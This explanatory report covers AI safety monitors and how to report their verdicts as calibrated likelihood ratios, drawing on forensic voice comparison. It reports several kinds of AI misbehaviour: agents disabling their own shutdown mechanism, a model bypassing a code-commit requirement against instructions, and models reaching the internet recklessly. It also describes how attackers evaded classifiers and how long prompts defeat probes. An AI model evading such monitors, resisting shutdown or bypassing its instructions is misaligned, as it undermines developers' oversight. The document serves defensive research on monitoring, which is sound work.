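# Reporting AI safety monitor verdicts as calibrated evidence under distribution shift

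## What does an AI safety monitor report, and why does its meaning depend on the data?

An AI safety monitor is a classifier or language model that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activations and scores them for misuse by the user or misbehaviour by the AI system. A request for help with a cyberattack is misuse, and a coding agent working around a restriction set by its developers is misbehaviour. Developers run monitors because training alone does not make models reliably refuse harmful requests, and because AI agents now produce far more work than people can read. A monitor outputs a numerical score, but the people who rely on it often learn only whether the score was high enough to raise a flag. How strongly a flag indicates harm depends on the data, so the same flag can be near-certain evidence of harm in a test set and very weak evidence in live traffic.

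### Kinds of monitor, and who acts on them

The most direct design is a guard model, a separate language model that reads the text of a prompt or reply and classifies it. Meta's Llama Guard works this way, and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites it as the text-reading alternative to monitors that look inside the model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are also guard models, trained on synthetic examples that other models write from a "constitution", a document setting out permitted and restricted content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got around an earlier version, which judged prompts and replies separately. Some scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model refer to chemical reagents as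 food flavourings. The newer version reads each reply together with its prompt, in batches, while the model is still writing.

Guard models are expensive. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) reports that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to running costs. A cheaper alternative is a probe, a very small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model computes these anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. Google has deployed probes to detect cyber misuse of its Gemini models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments behind that decision. Developers also combine the two designs, with a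 probe checking everything and a guard model checking only what the probe flags. When Anthropic tried this on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of it to the guard model, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal.

Agents need a different kind of monitoring, because the harm may lie in a long series of actions that are not alarming individually. A language model reviews the transcript of the agent's actions. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* calls this monitoring "offline" because the review happens after the agent has acted, too late to intercept its actions. Human reviewers then examine flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond.

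The consequences of a flag differ considerably between these arrangements. With Constitutional Classifiers, one flag cuts off the rest of the reply without any person being involved. A person may review a flagged agent transcript, but most are never reviewed. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), roughly 100,000 transcripts are flagged at Anthropic each week, and people review about 50 of them.

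The most serious decisions concern users. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers examined it. The company banned the user but did not tell the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy told Canada's AI minister that this was because the company had seen no credible and imminent planning of violence (O'Leary, 2026). In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for the failure to alert the police. A mistaken referral can also cause harm by sending the police to the home of someone who was writing a novel.

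### From score to flag

Take a single prompt and a probe of the simplest kind that Kramár and colleagues tested. The language model processes the prompt and produces, at one chosen layer, a vector x_j for each of its n tokens. The probe multiplies each vector by a weight vector w that it learned in training, averages the results, adds a constant b, and passes the total through the sigmoid function σ, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

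s = σ( (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j + b )

The result s is the score. The monitor flags the prompt if s is greater than a threshold τ, which the developer has fixed in advance. The flag leaves out nearly all the information in the score, because a prompt whose score is barely above τ gets the same flag as one that scores 0.999.

Training pushes s, which lies between 0 and 1, toward the proportion of harmful items among similar items in the training data. So even with a perfectly trained probe, s is the probability that a prompt is harmful only for prompts drawn from that same mixture.

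At a given threshold, a monitor has a true-positive rate, which is the share of harmful items it flags, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of benign items it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study, which is more elaborate than the formula above, flagged 91.4% of short attack prompts and 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. On harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, its false-positive rate was 6.7%, almost ten times as high. A monitor therefore has a separate false-positive rate for each population of benign items, and a published rate describes only the population on which it was measured.

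A monitor's threshold depends on the data used to set it. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors on validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a security question counted less than a missed attack. Anthropic's researchers set thresholds so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Of two systems tuned to that rate, the older refused 0.073% of production traffic and the newer 0.038%. Neither rate is alarming, since both are below the target, but thresholds matched on one dataset produced different refusal rates on another. The two systems guarded different models, which may account for some of the gap.

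The probability that a flagged item is harmful depends on both the monitor's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of harmful items in the stream. Suppose a monitor has a true-positive rate of 91.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.7%, like the Gemini probe on short prompts, and is run on a million items. The base rates below are invented for illustration.

| Harmful items per million | Harmful items flagged | Benign items flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
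|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 457,000 | 3,500 | 99.2% |
| 1,000 | 914 | 6,993 | 11.6% |
| 10 | 9 | 7,000 | 0.13% |

The monitor is the same in every row. In the first row, which resembles a balanced test set, a reviewer who trusted each flag would almost never be wrong. In the last row, the reviewer would read well over 700 false alarms for each real case.

Real data can be even more imbalanced. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for incidents in which a model had reached the internet. A first scan, for signs such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them. A second scan by Claude led back to the four incidents the company already knew about, or one incident per 2.3 million first-stage flags. The first scan was deliberately crude, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that a flag may be very weak evidence of an incident when incidents are very rare.

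The meaning of a flag also depends on who produced the item. OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months, and IT Brief Australia reported that many of them came from deliberate red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behaviour to test the system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that when Anthropic had a model review those chats for harmful biology, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of which came from the company's own teams on the same infrastructure. A reviewer who knows which group an item came from should take that into account when interpreting its flag, even though the score is the same.

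### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data developers used to calibrate a system and the data they use it on. Statisticians distinguish three kinds, defined in terms of the input x and its correct label y, which here is harmful or benign.

In **prior shift**, the base rate P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not, so harmful and benign items each look the same as before. This shift is almost built into how monitors are trained. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained theirs on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to extract information about biological weapons, and they assume that such attempts make up a negligible fraction of real traffic. Under pure prior shift, both error rates stay the same, but the probability that a flagged item is harmful changes, as it does from one row of the table to the next.

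In **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs P(x) changes, while the correct label for any given input, P(y | x), stays the same. A change in prompt length is one example. A probe that averages over tokens works reasonably well when the whole prompt is the attack. If an attacker puts the same request in front of several code repositories, the request is just as harmful, but the harmful tokens become a tiny part of the average and the probe can miss them. In the Gemini experiments, a probe of this kind missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of very long ones at the same threshold.

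Much smaller changes, such as typing errors, also shift the activations, even when the model's interpretation of the user's intent stays largely the same. *Latent Undertow* (2026) starts from this observation. If a developer updates the underlying model but not the probe, even an identical prompt produces different activations and perhaps a different score.

**Concept shift** means that P(y | x) itself changes, so the same input should now get a different label. OpenAI's referral rules are an example. After consulting mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts, the company loosened its criteria to allow for users who pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing a target, means or time with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police. A monitor trained on the earlier referral decisions would now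 be wrong about that account, and studying its inputs would not reveal the error, because only the policy changed.

In practice, the three kinds of shift occur together. A new product may attract users who write longer prompts (covariate shift) and who attack the system less often (prior shift), in the same month that the developer rewrites its usage policy. It is still useful to distinguish them, because prior shift changes how likely a flag is to be correct, covariate shift changes the monitor's error rates, and a policy change alters the labels used to measure both.

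### Forensic voice comparison

Researchers in another field, forensic voice comparison, have worked for decades on scores whose meaning changes with the data. Forensic voice comparison helps a court decide whether two recordings contain the same person's voice. The speaker is disputed in the questioned recording, such as a threatening telephone call, and undisputed in the known recording, such as a police interview. In the 1960s some analysts compared spectrograms, which are pictures of sound energy across time and frequency, and called them "voiceprints" by analogy with fingerprints. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the analogy fails because ridges are part of the finger, whereas a speaker produces the speech signal anew each time, and the signal varies with the words, the speaker's state and the recording conditions. Modern automatic systems compute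 a score from both recordings that reflects how similar the voices are and how typical they are of other speakers.

The two recordings have usually come through different channels. A traditional telephone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, which distorts some vowels and removes much of the hiss of an "s". Mobile phones and compressed formats such as MP3 distort the signal in other ways. Morrison and Enzinger (2019) point out in *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison* that such mismatches can hide the differences between speakers or be mistaken for them, so that one speaker sounds like two. They also observe that a raw score can't be interpreted on its own. A bank can still use the score to decide whether to let a caller in, because it only compares the score with a threshold. But a court needs to know how strong the evidence is, so practitioners convert the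 score into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one side's account is true than if the other's is.

The resemblance to monitoring is fairly close, and the field has had strong reasons to take the problem seriously. Its errors can send an innocent person to prison or let a guilty one go. Its conditions change from case to case, so good results on studio recordings say little about ten seconds of speech over a bad line. And its practitioners have had to defend their numbers before judges, under questioning from people paid to find the weak points. In 2003 a federal court in Texas, in *Angleton*, excluded testimony based on listening and spectrograms because nobody had demonstrated that the method performed adequately. In 2015 the Court of Appeal in England, in *Slade*, rejected a partly automatic analysis because it was dissatisfied with the data behind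 the system and with the performance shown. (Testimony based on the trained ear, with no empirical testing at all, had gone in at the trial.)

Morrison, an expert witness in the 2018 Ontario case of *Dunstan*, took great care to match his data to the case. The questioned recording held about ten seconds of speech from a noisy, six-year-old call to a police call centre. He built and tested his system on calls that just over 100 speakers had made to the same centre, through the same recording system. His likelihood ratio was close to 1, so the recordings hardly favoured either side. Another expert used a recording of his own voice for comparison and made a strong claim about who was speaking. The judge severely criticised that expert, but she also had reservations about Morrison's method, including its novelty.

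Forensic practice varies, however. In a 2016 INTERPOL survey that Morrison and Enzinger summarise, half of the 44 police agencies able to compare voices reported a plain "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive", and only 18 used likelihood ratios in any form. The case for applying the better methods to AI monitors rests on an analogy, which has an obvious weakness. Morrison and Enzinger insist that a human practitioner select suitable data for each case, but a monitor processes millions of items a day. Its developers could at best select data for each *type* of traffic, and they would have to work out for themselves where one type ends and the next begins.

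## Why report a likelihood ratio instead of a flag or a probability?

A probability of harm depends on an assumed base rate, and a flag also depends on assumptions about how serious false alarms and missed harms are. When those assumptions come from a developer's test data, they may be badly wrong for the traffic the monitor is later used on. A likelihood ratio requires none of them. It only compares how often a given score occurs among harmful items with how often it occurs among benign ones, and a developer can estimate both from labelled examples.

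### The odds form of Bayes' theorem

Odds are another way of writing a probability. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 99% is odds of 99 to 1, and 50% is odds of 1. Let H₁ be the proposition that an item is harmful, H₂ the proposition that it is benign, and E the evidence, such as a monitor's score. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each proposition in the light of the evidence:

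P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁) P(H₁) / P(E)

P(H₂ | E) = P(E | H₂) P(H₂) / P(E)

Dividing one line by the other cancels P(E) and leaves the odds form of the theorem:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [ P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂) ] × [ P(H₁) / P(H₂) ]

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds of harm before anyone looked at E. If a score can take any value in a range, the likelihood ratio uses probability densities instead of probabilities, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

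In a courtroom, different people supply the two factors on the right. Under the *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021), the forensic practitioner states the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury multiplies it by their own prior odds. Cuellar (2025) gives the usual reason in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*. An expert who states a posterior probability has to judge the rest of the evidence, which is outside the expert's field and is the jury's job. Software vendors are in a similar position. In *Out of a hundred trials*, Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021) note that a speaker-verification system can't work out the prior from the recordings or learn it from a typical training database, because the prior depends entirely on where the customer uses the system.

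Most specialists in forensic statistics accept this division of labour. Lund and Iyer object that Bayesian decision theory applies to a person's own decisions, not to an expert giving a ratio to someone else. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2018) was written in reply to them. Extending the division to AI monitors is an argument by analogy. The team that builds a monitor can measure how its scores are distributed in each class, while the team that runs a particular product is better placed to know how common attacks are there and how serious a missed attack or a false alarm would be.

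Suppose a classifier calibrated on balanced data, half harmful and half benign, gives an item a 0.99 probability of being harmful. The posterior odds on that data are 99 and the prior odds were 1, so the likelihood ratio is 99. Multiplying that ratio by other prior odds gives the corresponding posterior odds.

| Harmful items in the stream | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Probability of harm |
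|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1/99 | 99 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1/9,999 | 99 | about 1/101 | about 1% |

The classifier's output of 0.99 is a correct probability only in the top row, but the likelihood ratio of 99 is correct in all three rows, as long as the scores within each class have the same distribution as in the calibration data.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

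Reading the 0.99 as a probability in the bottom row is the prosecutor's fallacy, also called the transposed conditional. Someone who commits it mistakes the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent for the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. For example, a prosecutor might wrongly argue that because only one innocent person in a million would match the evidence, the chance that a matching defendant is innocent is one in a million.

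The best-known victim is Sally Clark, an English mother whose two baby sons died suddenly, in 1996 and 1998. A paediatrician put the probability of two unexplained natural deaths in such a family at 1 in 73 million, and a jury convicted her of killing them. Mackor and Prakken explain two mistakes in *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio's of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events*. First, the paediatrician squared the figure for one death, as if two deaths in one family were independent. Mackor and Prakken use a better-founded figure of 1 in 850,000, which still gives a likelihood ratio of 850,000 in favour of murder over its negation. The second mistake was to ignore how rarely mothers kill two babies. With a prior of 1 in 1.7 million, which Mackor and Prakken chose for ease of calculation, the posterior odds of guilt are 1/2, or a probability of 33%.

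Cuellar describes the prosecutor's fallacy as reading an expert's likelihood ratio as the posterior odds, which is the same as assuming prior odds of 1. Training a classifier on balanced data builds in the same assumption, because both classes are equally common in the training set. A reviewer who takes such a monitor's score of 0.99 at face value in live traffic therefore commits the fallacy, even without having thought about prior odds.

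The mistake also does the most damage in work like monitoring, because a monitor scans a huge number of items with no prior suspicion about any of them. The nearest forensic equivalent is a database search. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives the example of a likelihood ratio of 10,000 linking a bullet to one gun on a list of 100,000, each initially equally likely to have fired it. The posterior odds for that gun are only about 1 to 10.

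People can still make the error when they are given a ratio. The official guidance for England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), therefore gives experts a standard paragraph for their reports. It warns that evidence may be more probable under one proposition even if that proposition is not the more likely of the two.

### Which shifts leave the ratio intact

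The likelihood ratio of a score s is f(s | H₁) / f(s | H₂), where f(s | H₁) is the distribution of scores among harmful items and f(s | H₂) is the distribution among benign ones. Prior shift changes the proportion of items in each class but not these distributions, so the ratio stays the same and only the prior odds need replacing.

The same reasoning gives a correction for monitors that output probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a content-safety classifier built on social-media posts of which 20% were unsafe, then used on posts of which 35% were. The correction shifts every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale. If the classifier gives a post a 50% probability of being unsafe, the odds are 1. Dividing by the old prior odds of 0.25 gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying that by the new prior odds of about 0.54 gives corrected odds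 of about 2.15, or a probability of about 68%.

There is a difficulty with this example, however. It attributes the rise to a new wave of adversarial content, and new adversarial content would probably score differently from the old. If so, f(s | H₁) has changed as well and the correction will be off. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), which deals with loan defaults, is more careful. It treats a changed default rate as one candidate explanation for bad probabilities and tests whether the errors fit it. (The test uses the true default rate in the new data. A monitor's operator would have to estimate the new base rate, which is a problem in its own right.)

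Covariate shift can change a flag's likelihood ratio even when the probe and the base rate of attacks stay the same. The Gemini probe flags 91.4% of short attacks and 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, so if all benign traffic is ordinary, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 91.4/0.7, or about 131. If harmless security questions, 6.7% of which the probe flags, grow to a tenth of benign traffic, the overall false-positive rate rises to 1.3% and the ratio falls to about 70.

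A probability can be more robust to covariate shift than a likelihood ratio. Covariate shift doesn't change the correct labels, so an ideal classifier that output the exact probability of harm for every full text would stay correct, while the likelihood ratio of its scores would change. Real monitors are far from this ideal. They compress long texts into one number, so inputs with very different chances of being harmful get the same score, and a change in the mix of those inputs makes both the probability and the ratio wrong.

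A speaker-verification system can separate speakers well and still report badly calibrated likelihood ratios. Brümmer and colleagues ran one system on three datasets. On very clean speech it separated speakers almost perfectly, with an equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where misses and false acceptances are equally frequent) of about 0.1%. But its likelihood ratios on that dataset were so badly calibrated that, for some priors, a user who relied on them would have made far more errors than one who ignored the recordings and always chose whichever proposition had the higher prior. A more complex system, trained on more varied data, was much better calibrated on all three datasets.

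With concept shift, the old ratio answers an obsolete question, because it still compares the classes as the old policy drew them.

### What a decision threshold should depend on

Somebody still has to decide whether to act, and the odds form shows where the threshold should lie. Let C_fa be the cost of acting on a benign item and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one pass. Acting has an expected cost of C_fa × P(H₂ | E), and letting the item pass has an expected cost of C_miss × P(H₁ | E). Acting is cheaper when the posterior odds exceed C_fa / C_miss, or equivalently when

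likelihood ratio > (C_fa / C_miss) × P(H₂) / P(H₁)

Brümmer and Swart (2014), in *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting*, apply the same rule to a criminal trial. In their model, a court convicts if the posterior odds of guilt exceed the loss from a false conviction divided by the loss from a false acquittal. They quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who suggested a threshold of 10,000, at which a judge would probably make no false convictions in a working lifetime.

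The same likelihood ratio from a monitor can justify one action but not another. Suppose 1 item in 10,000 is harmful. If missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as wasting a human review, an item is worth reviewing when its likelihood ratio is above about 10. If missing an attack is only 5 times as bad as wrongly suspending a customer's account, suspension requires a ratio of about 2,000. (The figures of 1,000 and 5 are invented.) An item with a ratio of 99 should therefore go to a reviewer, and the account should stay open. If 1 item in 100 were harmful, the threshold for suspension would fall to about 20, and the same item would justify suspending the account.

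Developers commonly fix a threshold on the raw score instead, often by choosing a false-positive rate. Brümmer and colleagues see no advantage in this beyond its apparent simplicity. The chosen rate holds exactly only on the data used to choose it, as Anthropic's refusal rates on WildChat and in production illustrate. The best threshold still depends on the prior and on how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody has written these down. Even a threshold that weighs different errors, like Google's for the Gemini probes, suits only one weighting and one mix of traffic. A classifier that has to cut off a reply while the model is writing it needs some threshold, but calibrated ratios would let its operator move that threshold when the base rate or the stakes change, without refitting anything.

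### What a flag discards

A flag is evidence, with a likelihood ratio equal to the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. For the Gemini probe on short prompts, this is the 131 calculated above. The absence of a flag is also evidence, and its likelihood ratio is the false-negative rate (8.6%) divided by the true-negative rate (99.3%), or about 1/12, so it lowers the probability that an item is harmful.

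But 131 is an average over all flagged items, from those barely above the threshold to those far above it. The split by score in the table below is invented, but its totals match the probe's rates. The last column assumes that 1 item in 1,000 is harmful.

| Score | Per 10,000 harmful items | Per 10,000 benign items | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 140 | 40 | 3.5 | 0.3% |
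| Higher | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 5% |
| Near the maximum | 8,000 | 10 | 800 | 44% |
| Any flag | 9,140 | 70 | 131 | 12% |

A reviewer who sees only flags has to treat all these items alike, although those near the maximum are over a hundred times as likely to be harmful as those just above the threshold. Forensic scientists have had the same problem with the word "match". *Twelve Guiding Principles and Recommendations for Dealing with Quantitative Evidence* (Balding, Fenton and colleagues, 2017) advises against reducing results to a statement that two items match, and recommends reporting how similar they are and what that implies for the hypotheses.

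Flags also lose weak evidence that could add up. Morrison and colleagues warn against the "defence attorney's fallacy" of dismissing a likelihood ratio because it is close to 1. Three transcripts from the same agent, each with a ratio of 5 for the same pair of propositions, would have a combined ratio of 125 if they were independent, even if none of them reached the threshold for a flag. But independence is a strong assumption. If all three scores are high because the agent works on a codebase full of security tools, the second and third transcripts add almost no evidence, and multiplying the ratios would greatly overstate its strength.

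### Propositions and the relevant population

A likelihood ratio compares two propositions, and changing either one changes the ratio. A flag from the Gemini probe has a ratio of about 131 for "attack versus ordinary prompt", but 91.4/6.7, or about 14, for "attack versus harmless security question". The flag has no single strength that holds for every comparison, so a report that gave the ratio without the propositions would be close to useless.

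In voice comparison, the second proposition depends on a relevant population, the people among whom the speaker would be found if the speaker is not the suspect. Morrison and colleagues recommend that practitioners tell the court which population they chose, so that it can judge whether they answered a relevant question. The choice can be awkward, as in a murder case Cuellar describes, where police found a zipper pull in the defendant's yard that was consistent with one missing from the victim's jacket. She gets a likelihood ratio of 101 by guessing that for every such pull in the state there were 100 of other kinds. Nobody had settled whether to count pulls in the city or the state, or those made in one year or over a decade.

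A monitor's developer faces this choice when choosing a benign dataset. Information about an account can help an operator decide which ratio to use. If the customer is known to be a security firm, security questions are the natural population, and the ratio of 14 is the appropriate one. That information should also change the prior odds, since security firms presumably commit fewer attacks than anonymous accounts.

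Brümmer and de Villiers (2014), in *What is the 'relevant population' in Bayesian forensic inference?*, add that the numerator and denominator must rest on the same background assumptions, or the ratio is meaningless. A developer could easily break this condition by measuring the true-positive rate on attacks written by red-teamers and the false-positive rate on customers' conversations. The two sets differ in harmfulness, but probably also in length, language and style. A monitor that had only learned to recognise red-teamers' prose would get an excellent ratio, but that ratio would be weak evidence of how well it detects attacks by real customers.

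The two propositions being compared may also not cover all the possibilities. Suppose a million prompts contain 1,000 attacks, 9,000 harmless security questions and 990,000 ordinary prompts. At its detection and false-positive rates, the Gemini probe would flag 914 attacks, 603 security questions and 6,930 ordinary prompts. An analyst who considered only attacks and security questions would find posterior odds of 914 to 603 and might report a 60% chance of an attack, but only 11% of the flagged prompts would be attacks. The odds are correct for those two explanations, but they can't be converted to a probability while a third is possible.

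This problem also arises in court. Mackor and Prakken discuss a Dutch couple charged with insurance fraud after 56 car-park collisions in 74 months. The forensic expert compared two hypotheses. The first was that the couple had a normal risk of accidents and many of the collisions had a systematic cause. The second was that they had an extremely high risk of accidents and every collision was a coincidence. The likelihood ratio was above a million. But the hypotheses left out other explanations, such as normal drivers having extraordinarily bad luck, so the court could not derive a probability of guilt from them. The first hypothesis also assumed, though this was not stated in the report, that there had been 56 deliberate collisions, which very few drivers would ever cause. That assumption raised the likelihood ratio but lowered the prior odds, and the judges saw only the ratio.

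Mackor and Prakken would prefer experts not to report on non-exhaustive pairs of hypotheses. Balding and colleagues accept a limited set of hypotheses if the expert explains the limitation. Mackor and Prakken's stricter rule seems hard to follow for monitors, since nobody can list every benign reason for a high score. A developer could still make the pair exhaustive by defining the alternative as "any item that is not harmful" and taking the relevant population from real traffic, but this averages over very different benign items.

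### "Deleted the logs" and "meant to evade oversight"

Propositions about AI agents are also difficult because people usually want to know about motives, while monitors mostly record behaviour. The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance separates questions about the source of a trace (is this the suspect's blood?) from questions about an activity (did the suspect strike the victim?) and questions about the offence, which include intent. Experts may give evidence about a wound, but the court decides whether there was a criminal "wounding". Strong evidence on one level may be weak on the next, because a person can leave blood at a scene for innocent reasons.

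The same holds for an agent that may have deleted its logs. If the command history shows the deletion, nobody needs a likelihood ratio to establish it. The international standard, ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), likewise treats interpretation as unnecessary where an observation directly answers the question. The evidence about intent is then the deletion itself, and its ratio is

P(deletes logs | means to evade oversight) / P(deletes logs | does not)

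Suppose that an agent trying to evade oversight would delete logs in 30% of such tasks, and that other agents would do so in 1%, perhaps to free disk space. Even if the deletion is certain, the likelihood ratio for intent to evade oversight is only 30. If the only evidence is a monitor's score with a ratio of 99 for deletion, and the score depends on intent only through the deletion, the ratio for intent drops to about 15. Nobody has good estimates of the 30% and the 1%, so a precise ratio for intent would be largely guesswork.

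Innocent explanations for alarming behaviour are common enough to matter. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models misbehave, collects ten cases in which researchers found one. In one case, models working on mathematics problems disabled the mechanism that would shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped doing this when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over finishing the problems. The essay distinguishes misalignment, in which the system knowingly violated the user's intent, from mistakes, in which it caused harm without realising.

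Investigators can gather evidence on that distinction by changing the situation and watching what the model does. In one test, Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model from China, had to fix a large number of existing errors before it could commit code to a library. In 13% of runs it bypassed this requirement, contrary to its instructions. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as one would expect if it was avoiding work. The investigators then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If it was hiding the shortcut, it should have limited the reviewer's view more often after cheating, but it never showed that pattern.

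This result is evidence against deliberate concealment, but it is hard to say how strong. A model that suspected a test or misunderstood the choice might behave the same way whatever its motives, and then the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. *Model Incrimination*, the paper on these experiments, calls this an absence-of-evidence case and acknowledges confounding factors that limit confidence in it.

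An agent's behaviour may not fit neatly under either "meant to evade oversight" or "made an innocent mistake". For example, when Anthropic investigated the incidents in which its models had reached the internet, it found recklessness (a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task) and a tendency for Claude to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. If developers followed the forensic rule, a monitor would report on behaviour, such as whether the agent deleted logs it had no permission to delete, and investigators would consider motive separately.

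### From "same speaker?" to "which class?"

The odds form applies both to voice comparison, which tests whether two recordings share a source, and to monitoring, which involves determining which of two classes a single item belongs to. Its derivation requires only two mutually exclusive propositions and some evidence whose probability differs between them. Forensic scientists already use likelihood ratios for problems other than comparing sources. For example, *Evaluation of Forensic Data Using Logistic Regression-Based Classification Methods* obtains them from classifiers applied to physical and chemical measurements.

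The numerator is harder to define and estimate for a monitor than for voice comparison. In voice comparison, it depends on how similar two recordings of one person tend to be, which a practitioner can study by recording people twice. Whether two recordings come from the same person is also a fact that no policy can change. A monitor's numerator requires a population of harmful items, and the developer's policy determines what counts as harmful. Attackers also change that population deliberately, by trying prompts until one gets a low score. Criminals disguise their voices too, and Morrison and colleagues list disguise among the conditions that affect a recording, but a caller usually can't test a disguise against the forensic system thousands of times beforehand. A likelihood ratio for attacks therefore applies only to attacks like those in the calibration data, and a novel attack may be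 very different from them.

Prior odds are easier to estimate for a monitor than in court. A jury's prior depends on witnesses, alibis and everything else about one particular crime, whereas an operator can at least try to estimate how common harmful items are in a stream. *The role of prior probability in forensic assessments* (Thompson, Vuille and colleagues, 2013) describes a disagreement even within forensic science about whether experts should consider prior probabilities, and Mackor and Prakken think experts on rare events can sometimes say something useful about them. An AI developer has less reason than a court expert to withhold the base rate. Its monitor could report the likelihood ratio, the assumed base rate for that stream and the resulting probability, and anyone with a better estimate of the base rate could recalculate the probability.

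## How is a score turned into a calibrated likelihood ratio, and how is it checked?

A monitor's developer has items labelled harmful or benign, each with the monitor's score, but does not know the two score distributions that a likelihood ratio compares. The developer uses some of the labelled items (the calibration data) to calibrate the monitor, which means fitting a function that converts scores to likelihood ratios, and the rest (the validation data) to check whether the ratios are about right. Forensic scientists developed the methods below for comparing voices, glass fragments and texts, so applying them to monitors is again an argument by analogy.

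### Fitting a line to the scores

Suppose that harmful and benign scores each follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with different means but the same variance. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Models in Forensic Voice Comparison*, work through an example with same-speaker and different-speaker scores. With the classes renamed, harmful scores have a mean of 0.5, benign scores have a mean of −1.5, and the variance is 1. At a score of 0.5, the harmful density is 0.399 and the benign density is 0.054, so the likelihood ratio is 7.39. Repeating this at every score x shows that the natural logarithm of the ratio follows a straight line:

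ln LR = a + b·x, where b = (μ₁ − μ₂)/σ² and a = −b(μ₁ + μ₂)/2

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the harmful and benign means, and σ² is the variance. In the example, b is 2 and a is 1, so a score of 0.5 gives ln LR = 2, and the likelihood ratio is again e², or about 7.39.

Real scores seldom follow two Gaussians with equal variance, so practitioners usually keep the line but fit a and b by logistic regression, which works better when that assumption fails. Morrison (2021), in *Tutorial on logistic-regression calibration and fusion*, introduces the method with very little mathematics. The same method could be applied to a monitor's scores.

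1. Run the monitor on labelled items that played no part in its training. If its scores lie between 0 and 1, convert each score s to x = ln(s/(1 − s)), which for a probe simply undoes the sigmoid.
2. Search for the a and b that minimise the penalty (1/N₁) Σ ln(1 + e^−(a + b·x)) + (1/N₂) Σ ln(1 + e^(a + b·x)). The first sum runs over the N₁ harmful items and the second over the N₂ benign ones.
3. For each new item, compute a + b·x and raise e to that power. The result is the likelihood ratio.

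Dividing by N₁ and N₂ gives the two classes equal total weight, however many items each contains. Without this weighting, the fit would return posterior odds for the calibration data. With 1,000 harmful and 99,000 benign items, it would build prior odds of 1/99 into a, making every ratio about 99 times too small. Platt scaling, a closely related procedure in machine learning, usually omits the equal weighting.

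The offset a multiplies every ratio by the same factor, so it corrects a monitor whose ratios are all too high or all too low. The slope b raises every ratio to a power. A slope below 1 corrects overconfidence by moving ratios closer to 1. For example, a slope of 0.5 turns a ratio of 10,000 into 100 and a ratio of 1/100 into 1/10. A slope above 1 corrects ratios that are too close to 1. Neither parameter changes the order of the items, so calibration cannot make a monitor better at separating attacks from ordinary prompts.

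A second model as crude as a line can repair the output of a sophisticated one because the line has only two parameters to estimate. Morrison and Poh, in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*, give the contrasting example of a voice model with 85,988 parameters, which practitioners seldom have enough recordings to estimate well.

### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

The usual measure of the result is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

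Cllr = ½ [ (1/N₁) Σ log₂(1 + 1/LR) + (1/N₂) Σ log₂(1 + LR) ]

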